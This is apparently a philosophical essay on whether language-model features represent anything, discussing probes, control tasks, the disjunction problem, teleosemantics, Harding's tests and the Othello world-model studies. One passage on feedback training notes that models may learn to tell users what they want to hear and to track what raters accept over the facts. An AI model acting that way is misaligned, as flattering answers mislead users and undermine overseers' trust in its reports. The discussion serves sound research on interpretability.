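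Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, tested whether three models encode how two words are related. The words might be synonyms (happy, joyful) or antonyms (happy, sad), or the second might be more general than the first (dog, animal) or more specific (dog, beagle). They took 1,000 pairs of each kind from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and added 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put each pair into three neutral sentences, such as "A and B are connected", which made 15,000 examples. At every layer, they averaged the activations over the sentence and trained a linear probe to choose among the five classes. No word appeared in both the training and test pairs, so the probe could not succeed by memorizing words.

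Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The table gives the highest accuracy at any layer.

| Relation of the second word to the first | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 49% | 54% | 74% |
| Antonym | 68% | 73% | 98% |
| More general | 54% | 56% | 75% |
| More specific | 58% | 64% | 84% |
| Unrelated | 55% | 68% | 93% |

The information is clearly there, and a simple probe can extract it more easily from the largest model. It is less clear how much of the probe's success is due to the model. A flexible enough classifier can learn a task from almost any detailed description of the input, and John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* in 2019 to check for this. In a control task, the researcher assigns random answers, for example by tossing a coin for each word in the vocabulary, so that "harbor" is always heads and "ticket" always tails. The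 model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can do well only by memorizing them. If a probe scores 97 percent at telling nouns from verbs but also 95 percent on the coin tosses, the 97 percent is weak evidence about the model. If it scores only 60 percent on the coin tosses, it has probably found something in the activations that it could not have supplied by memorizing. Diera and Scherp's study guards against some of this memorizing by keeping the training and test words apart. Its unrelated pairs are not a control task, because being unrelated is a real property of a pair.

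A probe that passes this check may still have found information that the model never uses. The model computes its activations from the text, and computation can't add Shannon information about a topic beyond what the text already contains. A plain file of the ferry passages therefore carries at least as much information about their topics as any layer of any model. A layer can put that information into a form that a simple probe can read, which is something like Dretske's digitalization. But the probe isn't part of the model, and a sentence like "A and B are connected" doesn't require the model to do anything with the relation between the words.

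Diera and Scherp also removed and inserted sparse autoencoder features, and in Llama this reliably changed which relation the probe chose. They measured the effect only on the probe and make no claim about the text the model writes. Interventions that change the model's own output are better evidence that the model uses a feature.

### The disjunction problem

Another objection applies even to information that the model uses. Suppose a unit fires at horses, and also at cows on dark nights. If covariation determines content, the unit means "horse or cow on a dark night," because that is the condition it covaries with best. Firing at those cows is then not a mistake, though we would like to say that the unit means *horse* and is wrong about the cows.

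Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984) gave the problem its best-known form. Whatever causes a supposed misfiring can be added to the content, and each addition improves the correlation and removes an error. For a strong example, suppose again that the ferry unit's 45 stray firings were on passages about canal boats and harbor tugs, and that the collection had no other passages about them.

| What the unit supposedly means | Passages that fit | Firings that are correct | Mutual information |
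|---|---|---|---|
| Ferries | 100 | 67% | 0.27 bits |
| Ferries, canal boats or harbor tugs | 145 | 100% | 0.52 bits |
| One of the 135 passages that set it off | 135 | 100% | 0.57 bits |

Adding the other boats nearly doubles the mutual information. Also leaving out the ten ferry passages that the unit missed raises it to 0.57 bits, which is the unit's own entropy and so the most information it could share with anything. Researchers who always chose the content that maximized mutual information would therefore end up with a unit that is never wrong. The reading that leaves out the missed passages is only a list, so nobody would seriously propose it, but mutual information alone is no basis for rejecting it. Dretske's definition also favors boats over ferries, because when the unit fires, the passage is certain to be about one of the three kinds of boat.

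The same question applies to Diera and Scherp's probe for antonyms. English antonyms often differ by a prefix such as "un-", so the probe might be responding to opposite meanings, to negative prefixes, or to the presence of either.

Dretske answered that only the learning period fixes a state's content, and whatever triggers the state later may be an error. Fodor doubted that there is any moment when learning ends. This is less of a problem for language models, because developers do stop adjusting a model's weights. But Fodor also argued that the answer fails even if learning does end. Suppose the unit's training included no cows on dark nights. The unit would have fired at one, since it fires at them as soon as training is over. Training therefore produced a unit that responds to horses or to cows on dark nights. Dretske can't dismiss what would have happened as irrelevant, because his notion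 of lawful dependence relies on it.

He could say that a teacher would have corrected the response to the cow. Fodor replies that the content would then depend on what the teacher intended, and the theory was supposed to explain intentions. A language model's training avoids this difficulty because the corrections are automatic. However, they correct the model's predictions of text, and don't directly correct the ferry unit for firing at a tug. If that firing improves the predictions, training will tend to preserve it.

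Fodor's own solution, published in 1987, was that errors depend on correct responses and not the other way round. Cows set off the horse unit only because horses do, but horses would set it off even if cows never did. Robert Cummins, in *Covariance II*, objects that whether errors depend on correct responses varies with how we imagine removing the correct ones. If a researcher stopped the ferry unit from responding to talk of decks and harbors, it might stop firing at both ferries and tugs, which suggests the tug firings depend on the ferry firings. If the researcher only stopped it from responding to the word "ferry," it might still fire at tugs, which suggests they don't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, no solution has won general agreement, and critics keep finding that the proposals implicitly rely on meaning to explain meaning.

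### Do different models converge on the same representations?

Comparing models might seem to help identify their content. If networks trained separately on different data end up organized in the same way, the world they have in common may explain it, and their content may be whatever they converge on. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis," a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, proposes that networks are converging in this way as they become more capable, with even image and text networks approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

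Gröger, Wen and Brbić repeated the main test in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). They gave 1,024 pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures with the most similar activations, did the same for its caption, and counted how many of the ten captions belonged to the ten pictures. This *neighbor overlap* is a local measure. They also used a global measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all the pairs at once. Before any correction, both measures were higher for more capable language models.

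However, Gröger and colleagues found that part of the rise is not due to convergence. Models with longer lists of activations get higher CKA scores by chance. Models with more layers also tend to score higher, because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, and more layers mean more chances of a good match. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, and counted only similarity above a level that shuffled captions rarely reached. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for neighbor overlap it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models' representations are becoming more alike in which things are neighbors, but not in how far apart things are.

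This more modest conclusion is also disputed. Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, used much larger collections and looked at the single nearest neighbor. The overlap between vision and language models fell about fiftyfold, compared with at most twofold between models of the same kind. They think the earlier agreement mostly reflected broad categories. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that they would expect some of the fall, because nearest neighbors are closer together in a larger collection and the test is therefore finer. They also argue that correcting a score based on the best match over layers can itself erase a global trend. When they compared fixed layers, CKA still rose with the size of the language model, so they regard global convergence as an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls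 the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", which is hard to reconcile with the disagreement about what is converging.

Language models can have highly similar activations without having learned anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity score (CKA) of 0.864 between models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. Untrained networks can hardly share a model of reality, so a common architecture must be enough to make their activations similar.

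In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) argue that alignment between models, however strong, would not tell us what they represent. Measures of alignment look for similar patterns of response, so the disjunction problem arises again. Suppose two models both place passages about tugs next to passages about ferries. They would agree perfectly whether both represent boats or both represent ferries and mistake tugs for them. Landau and Keren take the corrections by Gröger and colleagues as a sign that this worry matters in practice. But those corrections address chance similarity, a different problem that better statistics can fix. Even with no chance similarity, we still wouldn't know whether two models shared an insight or a mistake.

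Convergence between models could rule out some candidates. If a vision model trained only on images and a language model trained only on text group things in the same way, the grouping probably isn't just a matter of spelling or shape, because the first wasn't trained on the word "ferry" and the second wasn't trained on pictures of one. That would be progress, but it would not help us decide whether the content is ferries or boats. To decide that, Landau and Keren recommend studying what a state does for the rest of the system and how it contributes to success and failure at particular tasks.

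### Dretske's later appeal to function

Dretske moved in the same direction during the 1980s. In a 1986 paper on misrepresentation, which Cummins discusses, he proposed that a state means that something is the case if the state's *function* is to indicate that it is. If someone fills a car's tank with water, the gauge still reads "full". The reading then carries no information about fuel, but the gauge's function is still to indicate fuel, so the reading is wrong. A gauge gets its function from the people who make it, so Dretske needed functions that nobody assigns. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he looked for them in what an individual learns.

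Functions can be as hard to determine as contents. Dretske's example was a marine bacterium with tiny internal magnets. In the northern hemisphere the magnets steer it downward, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill it. Its southern relatives have reversed magnets, so one moved to the North Atlantic swims up and dies. If the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free water, they have misrepresented its location, but if their function is only to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, they have worked correctly.

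Dretske thought that functions become more definite in creatures that can detect the same thing in several ways and can learn new ways. When many different signs of oxygen-free water can set off the same internal state, the water itself, rather than any of those signs, is a good candidate for what the state indicates. Cummins grants that this is progress, but he thinks it doesn't depend on the appeal to function, because Dretske rules out the rival functions by asking what the state would covary with under ideal conditions. To apply this to the ferry unit, we would have to know whether ideal conditions include tugs.

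## The view that content comes from function and use

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. Roughly, hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, and the noise made no difference. A heart that stops pumping still has that function, so doctors can call it defective. *Teleosemantics* is a family of theories that explain semantic content by such functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, defenders of these theories usually take a thing's function to be whatever natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. An internal state with such a function can therefore be in error even if nobody has set a standard for it.

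### Consumers and rewards

Ruth Millikan, who published a founding version of the theory in 1984, looks at what uses a state instead of what produces it. The user, or *consumer*, is a later part of the system that reads the state and acts on it. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, explains her theory with honeybees. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and other bees watch the dance and fly off in a matching direction for a matching distance. Suppose two seconds of vertical waggling sends them 400 meters toward the sun. On Millikan's theory, the dance's meaning is the condition that explains why flying there after such a dance helped earlier colonies survive and reproduce. That condition is nectar 400 meters away toward the sun, so the dance means that there is nectar at that spot, and it is false if there is none today.

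This content depends only on the occasions when the behavior was useful, and these may be rare. Few sperm fertilize an egg, though that is their function. Likewise, a beaver's tail slap could mean danger even if most slaps were false alarms, as long as the few real dangers explain why beavers respond to slaps at all.

Millikan's theory is harder to apply to states that an individual learns. She argues that a learning mechanism can pass on its own function. If evolution gave infants a mechanism for tracking individual faces, the state it forms in response to a father's face has the function of tracking the father. Shea replies that many learning mechanisms are too general to pass on a function in this way. Someone who learns to recognize the song of a loon, a water bird, has a new state whose function might be to track loons, one particular loon, or a pattern of sound. The mechanism's general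 function of finding useful patterns doesn't favor any of these. The procedure that trains language models is at least as general.

Dretske's later theory, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), bases content on the individual's own history of rewards. An animal sees a light, reaches to the right and gets a peanut. After several repetitions, the light produces a brain state that reliably causes the reach. Reaching right was rewarded because the light indicated a peanut there, so learning gave the state control over the reach because of what the state indicated. For Dretske, the state's content is that there is a peanut on the right. If an experimenter later turns on the light without supplying a peanut, the state still has the function of indicating one, but it is false.

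This gives Dretske a better answer to Fodor's example of a horse unit that would also fire at cows on dark nights. Under the later theory, such firings affect the unit's content only if they contributed to the reward. The unit could even fire at cows throughout training and still mean *horse*, if only its firings at horses were rewarded. For the invented ferry unit, firing at tugs may also have been rewarded, since talk of docks and decks is likely to follow mentions of either boat. In that case the unit means something like *boat*, and firing at a tug was not a mistake.

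### Shea's account of success and failure

Shea's theory starts from how cognitive scientists use the unconscious states they posit to explain behavior. They explain a rat's success in finding food in a maze by its accurate representation of where the food is, and they look for a misrepresentation when it fails. Shea therefore needs a definition of success that doesn't already assume content, and he bases it on what he calls *task functions*.

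An outcome is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions. The system must produce the outcome robustly, in response to different inputs and in different external circumstances. It must also produce the outcome because of natural selection, learning from feedback, the outcome's contribution to an organism's survival, or deliberate design. The first three explanations concern the past. Shea rejects functions based on likely future benefits because almost any behavior would help in some circumstances.

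He illustrates the theory with a simple machine that moves along a line to a power source. Suppose the power source is at position 10. The machine stores a target number, which it reset at random until it recharged at position 10. The target has stayed at 10 since. A sensor records the machine's current position. The machine subtracts this reading from the target, drives forward if the result is positive and backward if it is negative, and stops at zero. From position 4, the difference is 6, so the machine drives forward until the reading is 10.

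Now suppose dust makes the sensor read 3 too high. The machine stops at position 7, where the reading is 10, and its battery runs down. According to Shea's theory, the machine failed because the reading misrepresented its position. Before the dust, the machine reached the power source because the reading matched its position. Someone could object that the reading was never wrong, since it correlates perfectly with "position plus the effect of dust", but that correlation doesn't explain the machine's earlier success.

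Shea also wants talk of content to explain behavior better than a plain description of causes would. A rifle's firing pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement fires the bullet. We could say that the pin represents the trigger as pulled, but this would add nothing to the causal explanation. Shea thinks the same of Dretske's magnetic bacterium, so he sees no need to decide whether its magnets represent oxygen-free water or the direction of the field. If a feature fires on "San" and raises the probability of "Francisco", saying that it represents something might likewise add nothing to the causal explanation.

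One objection is that psychologists explain much besides success and failure, including the effects of brain damage. Shea replies that such explanations rely on properties of the vehicles rather than on their contents.

### Harding's tests

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns ideas like these into experiments. Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input if the pattern carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property. She intends these criteria as common ground between theories of content.

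| Criterion | What the researcher does | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Trains a probe for the property and tests it on new inputs | The probe predicts the property well |
| Use | Makes the property harder to read from the activation and leaves other properties alone | The output gets worse in the expected way |
| Misrepresentation | Takes an input on which the model fails and corrects what the activation indicates about the property, again leaving the others alone | The output improves in the expected way |

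Nobody knows how a model's later layers read a given property from its activations, so Harding trains many probes as stand-ins for those layers. A change to an activation counts as a test of whether the model uses information about the property only if it makes every plausible and successful probe for that property less certain. The change must also leave the readings of probes for other properties almost the same. No experiment can check all possible probes and properties, so she treats these requirements as ideals that real experiments approach to different degrees.

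One example is a feature for whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The probe readings below are invented, but the test of use follows an example in her paper. When a model processes "the man with the children", a probe trained on other sentences assigns a 98 percent probability to *singular*. The entropy is only 0.14 bits, so the activation carries clear information about grammatical number.

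To test use, the researcher changes the activation until the probes give 50 percent to each answer, which raises the entropy to 1 bit. Before the change, the model gave 99 percent to "is" and 1 percent to "are". If it now gives 50 percent to each, it was probably using the information. If it gives 99 percent to "was" and 1 percent to "were", its prediction may be worse, but it still favors a singular verb, so the result is no evidence of use. The researcher also needs to check that the change hasn't disrupted the model's representation of the sentence's structure, because a model that can't identify the subject might also split its prediction equally.

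The misrepresentation test requires a case where the model makes a mistake. Suppose the model continues "the key to the cabinets" with "are", and the probes assign a probability of only 20 percent to *singular*, which is −log₂ 0.2, or 2.3 bits, short of the truth. The researcher changes the activation until the probes assign 90 percent to *singular*, which cuts the gap to about 0.15 bits. If the model now prefers "is", the activation had misrepresented the number of the subject. If it still prefers "are", the mistake probably arose elsewhere.

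A similar test could help with the ferry unit, whose 45 stray firings were on passages about tugs and canal boats. A researcher could silence the unit on those passages and measure how well the model predicts the text that follows. If the predictions improve, the firings look like errors. If they get worse, the model was making good use of the unit for boats in general. Mutual information couldn't distinguish these two cases.

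The researcher still chooses the task and supplies the correct answers. Harding accepts that her account is relative to a task and doesn't settle whether models represent the world independently of human interpretation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that relativity to a task makes claims about representation less general, and so less useful as explanations. It also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, because a mostly inaccurate representation can still produce success. For example, a hiker who believes that every wild mushroom is poisonous is wrong about most of them and stays healthy. Correcting the belief wouldn't improve the hiker's health, so a test that looks for improvement would miss the error. Chalmers thinks a theory of content must allow for misrepresentation, but he doesn't think the possibility of misrepresentation determines the content. Harding's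 test seems more useful for choosing between proposed contents than for explaining why a state has content at all.

### The objection to iterative null space projection

Harding uses her criteria to criticize *iterative null space projection*, a popular test of whether a model uses a property. A researcher trains a linear probe for the property, removes from every activation the information the probe used, trains a new probe on the remainder, and repeats this until new probes fail. If the model then does worse, the researcher concludes that it was using the property.

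Harding objects that removing one property can damage others. Suppose an activation has two numbers, 2 and 1. The probe for singular and plural reads only the first number. A probe for tense reads 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, which is 2.0. Removing the singular–plural information sets the first number to zero, which lowers the tense reading to 0.8. If the model's output gets worse, the cause could be the loss of either property. Some overlap is unavoidable if a model encodes more properties than its activations have dimensions, as language models probably do.

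The method can also remove too little. It only prevents linear probes from recovering the property. The researchers who introduced it found that a nonlinear probe could still do so, which means later layers might too. Harding still thinks the method provides rough evidence, but she suggests instead changing activations in small steps, with a penalty whenever the outputs of probes for other properties change.

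### When a state is like a belief

A feature for grammatical number could pass all of Harding's tests without being anything like a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) discusses internal states that seem to mark sentences as true or false, and proposes four conditions for calling such a state belief-like.

- **Accuracy:** the state should usually mark sentences correctly on subjects where the model ought to know the answer.
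- **Coherence:** it should respect logic and paraphrase, so that a model that accepts "Paris is in France" rejects "Paris is not in France".
- **Uniformity:** one way of reading the state should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- **Use:** the state should guide what the model outputs.

A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein showed why several conditions are needed when they tested earlier probes by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. The probes were more than 80 percent accurate on a set of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent, even after they gave the probes some training on other negated sentences. This showed that the probes had not been detecting truth. Williams and colleagues report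 that this criticism led other researchers to build better datasets and to test whether the states they found affected the model's output.

Coherence alone isn't enough either. "Believed by most Westerners" and "true and easy to verify" fit the same logical patterns nearly as well as "true" does. This resembles the disjunction problem, and adding more well-established facts won't necessarily solve it, because all three properties coincide on them.

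Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy partly because true beliefs should help explain a model's success, which is close to Shea's reasoning. But they also want the description to be useful to people studying the model. Their four conditions therefore indicate when "belief" is a helpful word, and a state could meet all of them without our knowing what gave it its content. According to teleosemantics, that content has to come from training.

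### What training selects for

The first stage of training repeatedly adjusts a language model's weights to raise the probability that the model gives to the actual next token (a word or fragment of a word). *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares this to natural selection, because arrangements of weights that reduce prediction error are more likely to persist, just as traits that increase fitness are. It concludes that the weights get their functions from their role in reducing error.

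The analogy between training and natural selection is imperfect, because selection works on a population of competing variants, whereas training calculates improvements to a single set of weights. This matters little for Shea's theory, since learning from feedback can create functions without competition. Shea also doesn't require each feature to have its own history of selection, because task functions belong to the outputs of the whole system. Features get their content by helping to explain how the model produces those outputs. Some features are probably by-products of training, as the heart's thump is a by-product of pumping, and these would have no content.

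Reducing error is too general to be what any particular feature is about. Every bee dance serves the survival of the hive, but the dances don't all mean "this helps the hive survive". Millikan gets a more specific content by asking what made each response successful, and we can ask the same about features. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that evolution favored reproductive success in people, yet we track the truth about some things because doing so helped. A model trained only to predict text might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict.

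*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) uses similar reasoning. It argues that people who call a model a next-token predictor, rather than a mere number cruncher, already rely on what training rewards, and that the same kind of reasoning should lead them to see more than next-token prediction. This rebuts a bad argument against functions that involve the world, but it doesn't show that training has created any such functions.

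### The charge that the functions are only about text

The philosopher Patrick Butlin doubted in 2021 that language models' outputs could be meaningful. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), he argued that predicting missing words is a task entirely within language. Suppose a novel describes a sinking ferry, and a model correctly predicts that the passengers will swim. The prediction would succeed whether or not the ferry existed. The text explains the success, so if a feature for ferries helped, its function would be to track what the text describes. The feature could still be wrong, for instance by firing when the passage is about a bridge. Butlin's argument therefore leaves room for features to have semantic content, but only about what the text describes.

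A natural reply is that much of what people write depends on how things are. If thousands of documents mention when a ferry leaves, and their errors are scattered, a model that has the correct time will predict them better than one that copies any single author. Training would then favor a state that tracks the actual departure time. That state is connected to the ferry only through documents, but the bees that watch a dance also learn about the nectar only indirectly.

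However, this works only as long as the documents are mostly right. If most of them give the same wrong time, predicting that time lowers the model's error, so training reinforces the prediction. A bee that flies to the wrong place, by contrast, finds no nectar, however many bees danced for it. In the first stage of training, the world affects what the model learns only through the documents.

When the documents are right, "the ferry leaves at nine" and "according to documents, the ferry leaves at nine" explain the model's success equally well. This illustrates the objection that functions are too indeterminate to give a state a definite content. PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content* describes this as the main objection to such theories. The case of the wrong timetable distinguishes the two contents and supports the one about documents.

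*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses evidence that Meta's Llama-2 models represent space and time, and points out that these representations came from predicting text rather than from embodied action, social participation or inquiry aimed at truth. *Externalists*, who think meaning depends on relations to the surrounding world, regard the latter three sources as decisive. Shea's theory is also externalist in this sense, but instead of a body or a community, it requires a history in which success depended on the condition the internal state represents.

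### Whether human feedback changes the functions

After the first stage of training, developers usually train a model further on people's ratings of its answers. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that this further training can give a model functions that involve the world. This argument is part of their answer to the *vector grounding problem*, the question of how a model's internal lists of numbers could be about anything outside language.

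Suppose a model says that the last ferry leaves at nine, and a rater checks the timetable before approving the answer. The model is rewarded because the ferry does leave at nine. A wrong answer would no longer be rewarded, even if a thousand documents gave the same wrong time. If raters check answers this way often enough, the departure time itself, and not only what people write about it, helps explain why training preserved the model's way of answering.

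But a rater who doesn't check may reward any answer that sounds right. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this kind of training as making models better at telling users what they want to hear. An internal state that tracks what raters will accept could then earn at least as much reward as one that tracks the facts. The function that training creates will depend on how carefully raters checked, and may differ between subjects. If the reward instead came from running code the model wrote, it would depend on whether the code worked.

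Many features will also have formed before the later training, when people first rate the model's answers. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) notes that human feedback modifies the goal of predicting the next token, but that goal usually remains prominent. Shea allows functions to come from very recent history, so an old feature could acquire a new function if training on the ratings preserved it for a new reason. Its content might then change even though it still fired on the same texts.

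Some of the behavior people want to explain has no such history. For example, a model can often perform a new task after seeing a few examples in a prompt. Harding is unsure whether this counts as the kind of learning that creates functions. The case for it is weak, because the weights stay the same and the effect lasts only as long as the conversation.

### Swampman and the accidental model

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, producing an exact physical copy of a person. This "Swampman" would walk and talk like the original, but he would have no history of evolution or learning. Teleosemantics implies that none of his internal states would have content. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which applies the theory to AI systems, acknowledges that this is arguably a bad result.

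Shea accepts the result for the first moments of Swampman's existence. He imagines two monkeys created in the same way, one of which reaches for grapes while the other reaches 15 degrees to their right. At first, nothing makes one right and the other wrong. But soon the first monkey's reaching has fed it and learning has reinforced the behavior, so reaching past a grape would now be a failure. Landau and Keren take this reply to show that the lack of an evolutionary history need not prevent language models from having representations. That seems right for a trained model and for its copies, which exist because of what the original learned.

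The reply is less helpful if a random number generator happens to produce the exact weights of a trained language model. Unlike Swampman, this accidental model can run without learning anything, because its weights can stay fixed while people use it. Shea's survival condition applies only to organisms. The model could therefore answer questions correctly for years without acquiring a function from learning, evolution or survival. Its users might adapt it for a purpose, but Shea doesn't treat functions that depend on a designer's intentions as a source of underived content.

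Every probe and intervention would give the same results on the accidental model as on the trained one. The accidental model would pass Harding's tests, because the researcher specifies the task, but on Shea's theory its features would represent nothing. A defender of Shea can say that content is supposed to explain how a system came to succeed, and that the accidental model succeeds only by luck. If so, studying only the finished model is not enough to establish what its features are about. Researchers also need to know what data it was trained on and which outputs were rewarded.

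## The view that content comes from structure and inferential role

Suppose someone spills a bottle of ink, and the stain happens to match the map of the London Underground. A traveler could use it to get from Paddington to Bank. Like the accidental model, the stain has no history of training, selection or design. It is useful because its lines cross and join in the same pattern as the Underground lines, and they did so before the traveler picked it up.

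Some philosophers think content starts with a match of this kind between a set of internal states and some part of the world. Others think a state's meaning comes from relations inside the system, specifically from what the system infers from that state. On either view, a feature has content only as part of a larger set, so studying it alone will not reveal what it means.

### Four towns and four vectors

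A *structural correspondence* pairs the members of one set with the members of another in a way that preserves relations. The relations in the two sets can differ in kind. On a bar chart, for example, differences in height can match differences in income.

In a made-up example, three towns, Birch, Cedar and Dune, lie along a straight coast, and a fourth, Alder, lies some way inland. A model computes an activation for each town's name. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but these have two: Alder is (2, 1), Birch (14, 6), Cedar (14, 10) and Dune (14, 17). The distance between the activations for Alder and Birch is √(12² + 5²), or 13.

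| Pair of towns | Distance on the ground | Distance between vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Alder and Birch | 130 km | 13 |
| Alder and Cedar | 150 km | 15 |
| Alder and Dune | 200 km | 20 |
| Birch and Cedar | 40 km | 4 |
| Birch and Dune | 110 km | 11 |
| Cedar and Dune | 70 km | 7 |

One unit always corresponds to 10 kilometers. There are 24 ways to pair four vectors with four towns, and only this one preserves all six distances. If we swapped the vectors for Alder and Birch, Alder would be 4 units from Cedar, although the towns are 150 kilometers apart.

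A structure can also be partly wrong. If Dune's vector were (14, 13), it would put Dune 30 kilometers from Cedar instead of 70. This is an error only if the vectors are supposed to map these four towns, rather than four others that they would map accurately. Robert Cummins dealt with this in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996) by separating a representation's content, the structure it shares with things, from its *target*, whatever the system is applying it to. Someone who tries to get around Paris with a map of London is applying a good map to the wrong target. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, who defended a similar view in 2004, also required the system to interpret the structure, which roughly means that the structure must affect how the system behaves toward the thing it resembles.

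### Newman's objection

Structural matches are easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman pointed this out in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman objected that if any relation counts, saying that a collection has a certain structure tells us almost nothing except how many things are in it.

The relation "less than 100 kilometers apart" holds between Birch and Cedar and between Cedar and Dune, but between no other pair of towns. We can make four spoons from a drawer match this pattern by assigning one to each town, in any order, and defining a relation that holds only between the Birch and Cedar spoons and between the Cedar and Dune spoons. This is allowed because in mathematics any set of pairs is a relation. With more relations defined this way, the spoons would match the whole table. If such a match were enough for content,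 the spoons would represent the towns, and they would also represent any other four things.

Interpretability researchers face a practical version of this problem. An activation space has thousands of dimensions, so even a researcher who considers only simple relations, such as distances and directions, may find one that fits by trying enough of them.

Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, reports broad agreement that a correspondence can ground content only if the system *exploits* it. Drawing on Shea, he divides this into two requirements. The first, *causal sensitivity*, is that later processing depends on the internal relation. Slight differences in color between neurons might happen to match something outside the brain, but they fail this requirement because nothing in the brain responds to them.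 The second, *success relevance*, is that the system does better at its tasks when the match is closer. Distances in a frog's neural activity might by chance match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain used the neural distances, their match with the asteroids would not explain how it catches flies.

Williams uses rats to illustrate a correspondence that plausibly meets both requirements. Each *place cell* in a rat's hippocampus fires most in one location, and cells for neighboring places strongly excite one another. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain runs this network while the animal is still and follows the strong connections to find a short path. A rat whose connections matched the layout of its surroundings poorly would take worse routes.

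The spoons fail both tests because the made-up relation has no effects and the spoons have no tasks. Requiring exploitation therefore answers Newman's objection, but it gives up much of the ink stain's interest, which was that it seemed to show a structure could have content whatever its history. Williams follows Shea in deriving a system's tasks from its history, so the accidental model has no more claim to content than before. Structure still determines much of what a state represents, but it no longer explains by itself why the state represents anything.

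This view also requires more evidence, because researchers have to show separately that the model exploits each relation. Most experiments on language models were not designed to do this.

### The Othello board

The best-known candidate for an exploited structure is in a small transformer trained on the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the transformer on 20 million randomly generated games, each written as a list of squares, without giving it the board or the rules. In new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. It did almost as well when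 trained without the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, so it had not simply memorized games.

A list of moves shows where each disc was placed but not what color it is now. Li and colleagues trained nonlinear probes to read the current state of each square from the activations. The probes' error rate was 1.7 percent at the best layer, compared with about 26 percent for an untrained network. They then changed the activations until the probe read a different color on one square, and checked whether the model's predicted moves fitted the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left unchanged. For 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. The results on impossible boards are especially good evidence because the model could not have learned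 the moves for those boards from examples.

Li and colleagues thought the model encoded the board nonlinearly because linear probes did badly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the problem was the choice of categories. Linear probes reached only 75 percent accuracy when they classified squares as black, white or empty, but 99.6 percent when they classified them as mine, yours or empty from the viewpoint of the player about to move. Adding the corresponding direction to the activations changed the predicted moves as effectively as the earlier method did. A researcher can therefore miss a match between a model's internal structure and the board by describing the board in the wrong categories.

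Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared both kinds of probe with classifiers that use simple features of the input. A classifier that is given who placed each disc, but does not compute the color changes, identifies 80 percent of the squares correctly. The linear black-and-white probe does worse, so its accuracy is not evidence that the model tracks the changes. On the mine-and-yours labels, the probe gets 99 percent, compared with 81 percent for the simple classifier.

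Nanda and colleagues also found that the model does not always compute the board first. From about the middle of the game, it often had the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board could be read off, though changing its internal representation of the board still changed its moves. Later summaries, such as the one in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), probably oversimplify by describing a two-step procedure in which the model updates the board and then uses it to predict moves.

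Other networks trained on Othello seem to learn only as much of the board as they need. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained such networks further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructions often contained mistakes but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. We would expect this from success relevance, since training never rewarded distinctions that made no difference to the next move. Vafa and colleagues found something similar with a transformer that predicted planets' orbits almost perfectly. After further training to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a different law of gravity for each sample of solar systems, and never Newton's.

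The Othello experiments might show a structural correspondence, or only 64 separate indicators, one for each square. The probes decoded the squares one at a time, and most of the interventions changed one square. Separate indicators could pass those tests, and a theory based on function could explain the content of each. However, changing one square also altered the predicted moves on other squares, in line with the board's geometry, so whatever uses the indicators must be sensitive to how the squares line up. Li and colleagues also plotted the probe's directions for the 64 squares and saw a rough grid, although an untrained network gave a jumbled version of one.

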